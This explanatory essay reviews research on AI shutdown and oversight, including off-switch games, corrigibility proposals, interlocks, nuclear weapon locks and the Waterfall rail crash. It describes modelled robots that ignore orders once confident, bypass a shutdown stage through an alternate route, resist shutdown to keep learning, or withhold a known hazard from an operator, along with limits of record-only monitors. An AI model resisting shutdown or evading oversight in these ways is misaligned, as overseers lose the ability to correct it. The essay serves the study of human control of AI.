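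In the simulations, the robot followed most orders at first and disobeyed more as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the human anyway. By then, her orders no longer affected what the robot did. The more erratic the human was, the more the robot eventually gained by ignoring her, though it also took longer to learn what she wanted.

This assumes that the robot has the right list of things she might care about. When Milli and colleagues removed some items from the list, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Adding irrelevant items did much less harm, because the robot became more obedient and still eventually did better than the blindly obedient one.

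They also tested a safeguard. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally while checking whether each one makes sense under its model. If many don't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot goes on obeying. This improved the robot's results when items were missing and barely worsened them when none were. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should one day decide intelligently when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

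### A robot that is confidently wrong

The check on the first ten orders works only if the robot understands those orders correctly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines how a programming error can prevent obedience that depends on learning. In CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns what a human wants from what she does.

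In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the human knows which. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code and counts the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. This robot rates the risky action best in either case, so it can only interpret an order to stop as a human mistake.

A faulty robot and a harmful risky action coincide in 5 per cent of games. These games lower the human's average score by 2.5 points, which is more than the 2 points that the best outcome could earn, so she loses points on average whatever orders she gives. Adding a shutdown order doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores that too.

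Carey then supposes that the programmers hard-code shutdown, so that the robot must stop on command whatever it calculates. The human can now order the safe action and, if the robot heads for the risky one, shut it down. She earns 1 point from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But this works only if the faulty robot can't avoid the stage where she can stop it. When Carey adds a route around that stage, the faulty robot takes it and the losses return.

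Rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown doesn't reliably fix the problem. If the reward is large, even a robot that works properly will switch itself off to get it. If the reward exactly equals what the robot expects to lose by shutting down, the smallest benefit from bypassing the button is enough to make the robot bypass it. Carey recommends a small shutdown module with code simple enough to verify, which would still work if the rest of the robot had serious faults. The robot must also have no incentive to remove the module.

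A related objection applies even if the robot has no bugs. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as the reply of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to Russell's research centre at Berkeley. The robot waits for the human's order because she knows something that it doesn't. Once it has learned all it can by watching her, her order adds no information and it has no reason to wait. A robot that foresees this might resist shutdown today so that it can finish learning and then act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had conceded part of the point. In their game the human's decision is the robot's only source of information, and they note that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and decide for itself.

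Defenders of the approach can answer that a robot that has really learned what its owner wants will do it, so stopping it would only hurt her. On this view, the danger is a robot that is confident but wrong, and the remedy is to give it a model broad enough to include the truth.

That is mathematically correct, but an off switch is most valuable when the robot's model is too narrow. Suppose the owner treasures the papers because they are in her late mother's handwriting, and the robot's model covers only financial and legal value. A year of watching her might raise its confidence to 99.9 per cent. It would then ask her only if it estimated that she made fewer than one mistake in 500, and few people are that reliable.

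### When each side knows something different

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows and more. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and shows that the robot may then do best by sometimes acting alone, even if the human is perfectly rational and both want the same result.

In their example, a person asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is either version 1.0 or version 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained code that suits either the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

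| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she has to answer without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0 she expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 and refuses. On version 2.0 she expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 and agrees. The average result is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The pair can do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, because old code does little harm on the wrong system, whereas new code crashes it. When asked, she still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. She can also now infer from being asked that the code is new.

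Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can safely make every decision. When each side knows something the other doesn't, giving the human more information can make the assistant ask her less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asked when she could see only the first digit of the version number. When she could see the whole number, the best plan was for the assistant to run one type of code without asking, and her average result improved from 1 to 1.33.

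These results depend on an exact measure of what the human wants. Garber and colleagues point out that such a measure may leave out some of her preferences, so a plan that scores higher isn't necessarily better for her. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considers a human who may be unable to rank her options at all.

Even a robot that knows about a danger may have no reason to report it. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that is about to fetch an item at high speed. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket is failing and that the load will probably topple. The operator can't see this. She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a hazard (a payoff of −840) and a 70 per cent chance of a clean pick (a payoff of +430). Her expected payoff from trusting the robot is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49,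 so she intends to trust it.

Asking her takes time worth 100. In Tong's game she decides whether she would step in without yet knowing whether the robot has asked, so a question wouldn't change her plan. The robot would lose that time and then carry out the pick anyway, so it doesn't ask, and the load falls.

If the operator and the machine had agreed that a question means "I have found a hazard", she would have stopped the pick. Tong calculates that this agreement is worth an average of 96 points per round, after subtracting the points lost by asking. The operator can also learn over repeated rounds to take questions seriously, though she might first have to see some loads fall. Her approval fails because she lacks information, as the Patriot crews' did, but here the machine has the information she needs.

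### Deference as a fixed priority

The robot in the off-switch game waits for the human only when it believes waiting is worthwhile. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a robot that waits regardless of what it believes. "Corrigible" means willing to accept correction or shutdown.

Nayebi gives the robot five goals in order of priority: waiting for the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. Each has a weight, and the weight on waiting is so large that the lower goals can't outweigh it. The robot scores +1 for waiting and −1 for acting alone, so if the weight is 100, it scores 200 points less by acting alone than by waiting. A task worth between −20 and +20 could offset at most 40 of those points.

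The robot with the box of papers would therefore ask at both 60 and 99.9 per cent confidence, even if its owner were wrong half the time. *The Oversight Game* (2025) compares the two approaches and notes that Nayebi's doesn't require the robot to be uncertain about what people want.

The rule lowers the owner's expected payoff when the robot is right. With 95 per cent confidence and an owner who errs three times in ten, waiting is worth 9.5 − 3.15 = 6.35, compared with 8.5 for acting. The owner loses about 2 points on each such decision but can stop the robot when it is wrong. Nayebi proves that obedience and benefit are logically independent, so an obedient robot can do harm and a disobedient one can do good. To guarantee a net benefit, he has to assume a vigilant human who switches the robot off whenever she should expect it to do harm. Staying vigilant is hard when the robot asks before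 every action, as the testers who approved dangerous commands showed.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that technical solutions of this general kind carry a high "safety tax" in lost performance. It also argues that the case for expecting AI systems to resist shutdown relies on assumptions that need more evidence. Whether such solutions are worth the lost performance depends partly on how likely and how strong that resistance is.

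Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, discusses a more unusual priority, making shutdown itself the AI's main goal. Such a system would have no motive to protect itself from people who wanted to turn it off, but Conitzer warns that it might pursue the goal destructively, or first create other powerful systems to make sure it stayed off.

A fixed priority also has to be implemented correctly. Nayebi suggests measuring a language model's deference by the probability it gives to a stop signal. The model would have to learn that response, so it might fail, much as a coding agent may ignore a written instruction. Nayebi's theorem allows for this by giving an upper limit on how often the robot fails, which rises as the learned goals become less accurate. There is no such limit if an attacker rewrites the goals. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can determine whether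 an arbitrary altered robot will ever disobey, although inspectors can check its behaviour over a fixed number of steps.

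## Interlocks that stop a machine until a human acts

An interlock makes an action impossible until some condition is met. It is separate from the machinery it controls, much as Carey wanted a robot's shutdown code kept in its own small module so that faults elsewhere couldn't disable it. Liu proposes putting an interlock before every irreversible action an automated system can take, with a judgment as the condition. Nuclear weapons and trains have had comparable devices for decades. One such device is a pedal that a train driver has to hold in position. In 2003 a driver lost consciousness, but the pedal apparently stayed under the required pressure, and seven people died.

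### How LERA would work

LERA has two layers. The judgment layer, LERA-J, determines whether the system may act in the present circumstances. It controls no machinery and outputs only a signal. The governance gate, LERA-G, blocks every action until it receives a valid signal from LERA-J, and no other component can open it. A bill-paying app built this way could calculate the best day to pay, but it could not send the money until LERA-G received the signal.

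Liu bases the design on two axioms. The first is that execution depends on "structural permission", whatever the system is capable of. If J is the judgment, G(J) the gate's authorisation and E the execution, then E is defined only once G(J) holds. The second is that execution must result from judgment, not just follow it, so a signature has no authority over a machine that would have started without it. A judgment need not lead to any action, however.

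Together the axioms change the default from acting to blocking. Liu's comparison with a circuit breaker fits only after the breaker has tripped, when the power stays off until someone resets it. In normal use, a household breaker lets current flow by default and opens by itself when the current gets too high. Even after a trip, the resident can reset it without looking for the fault.

Liu specifies no hardware or software for either layer. Any gate that opens for valid signals and stays shut otherwise applies a condition, although she insists that hers is not an "if–else construct". Her appendix gives a more useful test, which is whether the system can get around the barrier through its own decision-making. A software permission check passes that test if the agent it controls can't edit the check.

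Liu also leaves open who or what does the judging. LERA-J may combine algorithmic analysis, fixed rules and human judgment, and she says the choice of judge belongs to whoever governs the system. Yet she writes that LERA doesn't automate judgment, and that for now only people and the institutions they govern can bear responsibility for irreversible harm. These statements are hard to turn into a specification. Neither axiom would forbid a company from having a model write each judgment and an employee forward it to the gate.

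Liu would probably regard that as a failure of governance, not architecture. She is concerned with whether a judgment takes effect and sets aside its quality as "an optimization problem". She accepts that waiting for judgment will slow systems down, but thinks the delay is worthwhile where the consequences are irreversible.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

Since the 1960s, the United States has fitted nuclear weapons with locks that impose roughly the kind of constraint that Liu says is missing from today's automated systems, including military ones. She argues that judgment appears in these systems, but "never as a governing structural constraint" that must hold before the system can act.

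A permissive action link prevents anyone from arming a weapon without the correct code. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, an unofficial reference site, describes two different codes that must be entered at the same time or close together, so that no one can arm the weapon alone. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered the links for US nuclear weapons in Europe, according to *Permissive action link*, an online encyclopedia entry on doc.surf.

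Little more is publicly known about the mechanism. The summary of *Permissive Action Links, Nuclear Weapons, and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, a 2006 USENIX conference talk, describes the links as "combination locks" and says the talk will speculate about how they work. Outsiders therefore can't check how hard the locks are to bypass. But the design meets both of Liu's conditions, because someone must enter the codes before the weapon can be armed, and the weapon stays inert without them.

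Liu could answer that a bomb with a lock is a poor counterexample to a claim about automated systems because it doesn't choose its own actions, but that answer would narrow her claim considerably. She also likens LERA-G to an industrial safety interlock, and so concedes that engineers already know how to make an action wait for a condition. Whether they have neglected to do so in AI and automated decision-making depends on how those systems are built.

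The lock opens for anyone who has the codes, which represent a decision somebody made elsewhere. If the crew doesn't already hold the codes, their arrival indicates that someone with authority has released them. A code is therefore better evidence of a decision than a button that is always within reach. The evidence is still indirect, because the lock would also open with a stolen code or one that an official released after misreading a warning.

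### The driver's pedal

A permissive action link needs its codes once, before arming, whereas a train driver's "deadman" control requires the driver to act for as long as the train is running. On the Tangara, an electric train that entered service around Sydney in 1988, the driver could either keep a foot pedal in its middle position or hold a twist grip on the power lever. If he let go of the grip and put too little or too much pressure on the pedal, the system cut the power and applied the emergency brakes. A driver who did nothing therefore stopped the train, just as one who refused to continue would, at least if his feet came off the pedal.

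At 7:12 a.m. on 31 January 2003, a four-car Tangara with 47 passengers left Waterfall station, south of Sydney. The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall*, the official safety investigation, had to reconstruct the journey largely from signal logs, because the State Rail Authority had never switched on the train's data recorders:

1. The train pulled out normally. About 20 seconds later, the driver applied full power.
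2. The power stayed on as the train ran downhill, where he would normally have shut it off and then braked.
3. The train reached a left-hand curve with a limit of 60 km/h, 1.9 km beyond the station, at about 117 km/h. It could have stayed upright at speeds up to about 110 km/h.
4. All four carriages rolled over and struck the posts carrying the overhead wires and a rock cutting.

The driver and six passengers died, and the other 42 people on board suffered injuries.

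A Special Commission of Inquiry concluded in January 2004 that the driver had suffered a sudden cardiac arrest and that the weight of his legs had kept the pedal in position after he collapsed. NSW State Archives' *Special Commission of Inquiry into the Waterfall Rail Accident* summarises its findings. The Ministry's investigators were slightly more cautious, calling incapacitation highly probable.

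Police volunteers who matched the driver's height and weight, about 118 kg, tested the explanation by pretending to lose consciousness in a simulator. Someone heavier than 110 kg could hold the pedal in position with the weight of his legs alone if both feet were forward, and a volunteer as heavy as the driver could do it with one foot and his legs crossed. Tests in the unused cab of a moving train gave similar results. A limp hand could also hold the twist grip, but not reliably.

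Measurements on six trains help to explain this. Setting the pedal took 84 to 96 newtons of force, about the weight of a 9 kg object. It then stayed set until the force dropped to between 39 and 54 newtons, so a resting leg had to supply only about half the force of a deliberate press. The railway had not specified a minimum release force. After the crash, the deadman components from the wrecked train passed their functional tests. The pedal had probably worked as designed and received the input it required.

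### Fourteen years of warnings

In November 1988, the year Tangaras entered service, a driving instructor wrote to the railway's project manager that the weight of his legs would hold the pedal while the train was under power, and that jamming his feet under the cab heater had the same effect. The manufacturer replied in December 1990 that it couldn't reproduce the problem, but conceded three months later that the problem was theoretically possible with a driver heavier than 115 kg. The driver at Waterfall weighed about 118 kg.

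The railway commissioned risk assessments and considered adding a second device, but didn't fix the pedal. Railway Gazette reported that three successive safety reports had confirmed the instructor's warning, and that Commissioner Peter McInerney found the reports had been filed and forgotten. Managers had also ignored an incident in the neighbouring state of Victoria involving a similar pedal. RailCorp, the authority's successor, dismissed two senior managers after McInerney's interim report.

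Some drivers had meanwhile bypassed the pedal by wedging the handle of a red signalling flag between it and the desk. Investigators found matching wear marks in all 29 cars they sampled, though maintenance staff may have made some of them. There was no evidence that the driver at Waterfall had used a flag. Drivers had complained of strain injuries from operating the controls, which may be one reason some of them bypassed the interlock.

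The guard at the back of the train could override the driver with an emergency brake, but he never used it. He noticed the danger only when the train failed to slow at the usual place, and by then it was too late. According to the NSW Ministry of Transport, nobody had trained guards to recognise a speeding train, and some were reluctant to challenge a driver. The guard was probably also very tired. Speeding was common enough to hide the danger, since 77 of the 209 trains that had used that stretch in the previous eight days had average speeds too high to have kept within the limits.

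The state premier promised to fit the whole Tangara fleet with vigilance devices, which require the driver to respond at intervals. The commission's final report, in January 2005, went further and recommended that every train have at least two independent engineering defences against the driver becoming incapacitated. *Status of Waterfall rail accident recommendations* (2018), from the national rail regulator, ONRSR, listed that recommendation as implemented.

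### An act and a judgment

The pedal's switch gave the same reading for an alert driver's foot and an unconscious driver's leg. Li, Haoran Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a general result about such cases in *The Ineliminable Anchor*. Suppose two runs of a system leave identical internal records, but the system is still pursuing its authorised goal in only one of them. A monitor that reads only the record must give the same verdict for both, so it must be wrong about one of the runs. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help.

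Their everyday example is a reference in a scientific paper. An invented reference can have plausible authors, a title and a year, so someone has to look for the cited work to expose it; reading the paper more closely won't help. Similarly, better software for interpreting the pedal's switch wouldn't have revealed that the driver had collapsed. The train needed information from another source, such as his response to an alarm or its own speed on the approach to the curve.

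A vigilance device gets such information by requiring the driver to take a new action. If the driver operates no controls for a set time, it shows a light, then sounds an alarm, and finally applies the brakes. The weight of a leg isn't enough to cancel the alarm. The train crashed about 70 seconds after full power was applied, and the investigators judged that the type of device fitted to Sydney's double-deck intercity trains could have braked it in time. They also warned that on another stretch of track a train might reach a dangerous speed before even the fastest device completed its cycle.

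Such a device is good evidence that the driver is conscious, but weaker evidence that he is thinking about the next curve, because people can learn to answer an alarm by habit. This weakness is worse in pressure-based controls. Stewart (2020), writing for Britain's rail regulator, notes that tram controls that rely on the driver applying force don't necessarily detect inattention.

LERA would not remove this difficulty. Liu requires the gate to accept only signals that come from LERA-J, which protects against a forged signal from another part of the system. But at Waterfall the signal came from the proper source, so if the railway had treated the pedal as its judgment layer, the gate would have stayed open all the way to the curve. Liu's axioms also don't specify how long a judgment lasts. The requirement that judgment come first could mean entering a code once, as with a lock, keeping continuous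 pressure on a pedal, or responding to a vigilance device every minute or so.

Li and colleagues show how to calculate the number of steps allowed between checks. If each step in a task has probability p of being correct when all the earlier ones were, a run of L steps is entirely correct with probability at least p^L. To keep that probability at or above a target τ, a run can have at most ln τ / ln p steps, rounded down. With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, someone must check after every 13 steps.

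The result depends heavily on whether the checks work. Let q be the probability that a check corrects an error that has reached it, and assume it never spoils correct work. For a task of 100 steps, with eight checks, the chance that at least one check leaves an error in place is at most

1 − [p^13 + (1 − p^13)q]^8.

With q = 0.99, this is under 4 per cent. With the same number of compulsory checks, it would be about 99 per cent if the checkers caught only 13.6 per cent of errors, the rate at which testers refused Claude Code's planted commands. The second calculation is only an illustration, because catching an error in a long task isn't the same as refusing a dangerous command.

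### When blocking is dangerous

Cutting the power and braking is a sensible response to a driver's collapse because a stationary train is usually safe. The brakes must also be able to work without human judgment, like the automatic braking that Inagaki and Sheridan defended for cars. A designer who adopts LERA must therefore first decide which state is safe, then allow the machine to reach it without human judgment. An aircraft in flight may have no safe state within reach, and a train on fire in a tunnel may be safer if it keeps moving.

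A second train was heading towards Waterfall that morning with about 800 passengers. The wreck had disturbed the electrical circuits that detect trains on the adjacent track, so the signals there changed to stop, and the train halted about 4 km away. The signaller at Waterfall saw the disturbance on his display and at first thought it was a fault. If the signals had needed his confirmation before changing, the passengers' safety would have depended on him realising his mistake in time.

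Railway signalling also blocked by default, since the signals stopped trains whenever the track might not be clear, but no one had to judge that the danger was real. Liu proposes both that the machine should stay still until some condition holds and that the condition should be a judgment. Railway signalling shows that the first proposal can be valuable without the second.

Blocking can be a serious failure even for a nuclear weapon. According to the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the President authorises it and never otherwise. A lock that malfunctioned and blocked the weapon after a valid order would violate the first requirement. Deterrence depends partly on an enemy believing that the weapon will work when authorised.

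The choice of default matters most when no human answers. Suppose one in 100 requested actions would do harm and nobody is available to judge any of them. Blocking them all prevents one harmful action and 99 useful ones, so it is the better default only if that one harm outweighs the combined harm of stopping the other 99. Liu can reasonably expect that it will when an action is irreversible and a delay does little harm. But delays can do much more harm when many happen at once, as they did when Waymo's waiting cars blocked San Francisco's streets.

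### Keeping authority over purposes

Li and colleagues would let machines do more without human approval than Liu would. They define an "anchor" as any point where outside information or a standard authorised by people enters an autonomous system. An anchor can be a person who approves an action as it happens, or a specification that someone wrote months earlier and a program now applies. They think the need for anchors while the system runs can approach zero for work that software can check completely, such as verifying a mathematical proof or reconciling accounts.

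Li and colleagues still want checks before serious irreversible actions, and a human signature where the rules require someone to be accountable, as with a court's decision. They warn that operators without adequate evidence, time and powers may become "moral crumple zones" who take a disproportionate share of the blame. But they call for automatic safeguards where harm would occur faster than a person could respond, which a strict reading of LERA would rule out.

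They argue that people can hand over execution and routine checking as long as people keep the authority to set and revise the system's purposes and standards, and that people remain responsible. They cite Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument.

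The claim that human authority is "ineliminable" follows largely from definitions, though the word makes it sound like a discovery about machines. Li and colleagues consider only AI systems that serve human purposes, and they define the system's principal as the person or institution authorised to set its goal. Their proof about identical records doesn't show that the missing information must come from a person, since a sensor or a database could supply it, as they acknowledge. Their case for keeping people in authority rests on a view about who should answer for a system's effects. That view is reasonable, and Liu shares it, but the mathematics doesn't establish it.

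Their division of labour fits the Waterfall accident better than Liu's does. Engineers had set the 60 km/h limit in advance, with time to consider the curve, but nothing on the train enforced it. Automatic train protection, which brakes a train that is going too fast, would have enforced the limit when the driver could no longer exercise judgment. The commission recommended it in 2005. ONRSR had accepted an alternative design but still listed the recommendation as open in August 2018, with a target date of May 2021. Its public progress reports ended in 2020, according to its *Waterfall rail accident*.

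The investigators found that several speed boards between Sydney and Port Kembla were in the wrong place, some because the railway had not reviewed them after changing its rule about when a train may accelerate. A driver who knows the line can allow for a misplaced board, but an automatic brake programmed with the same error would enforce the wrong limit on every train until someone with the authority to change the limit corrected it. Li and colleagues leave open whether such a change would still take effect once an autonomous system is running.
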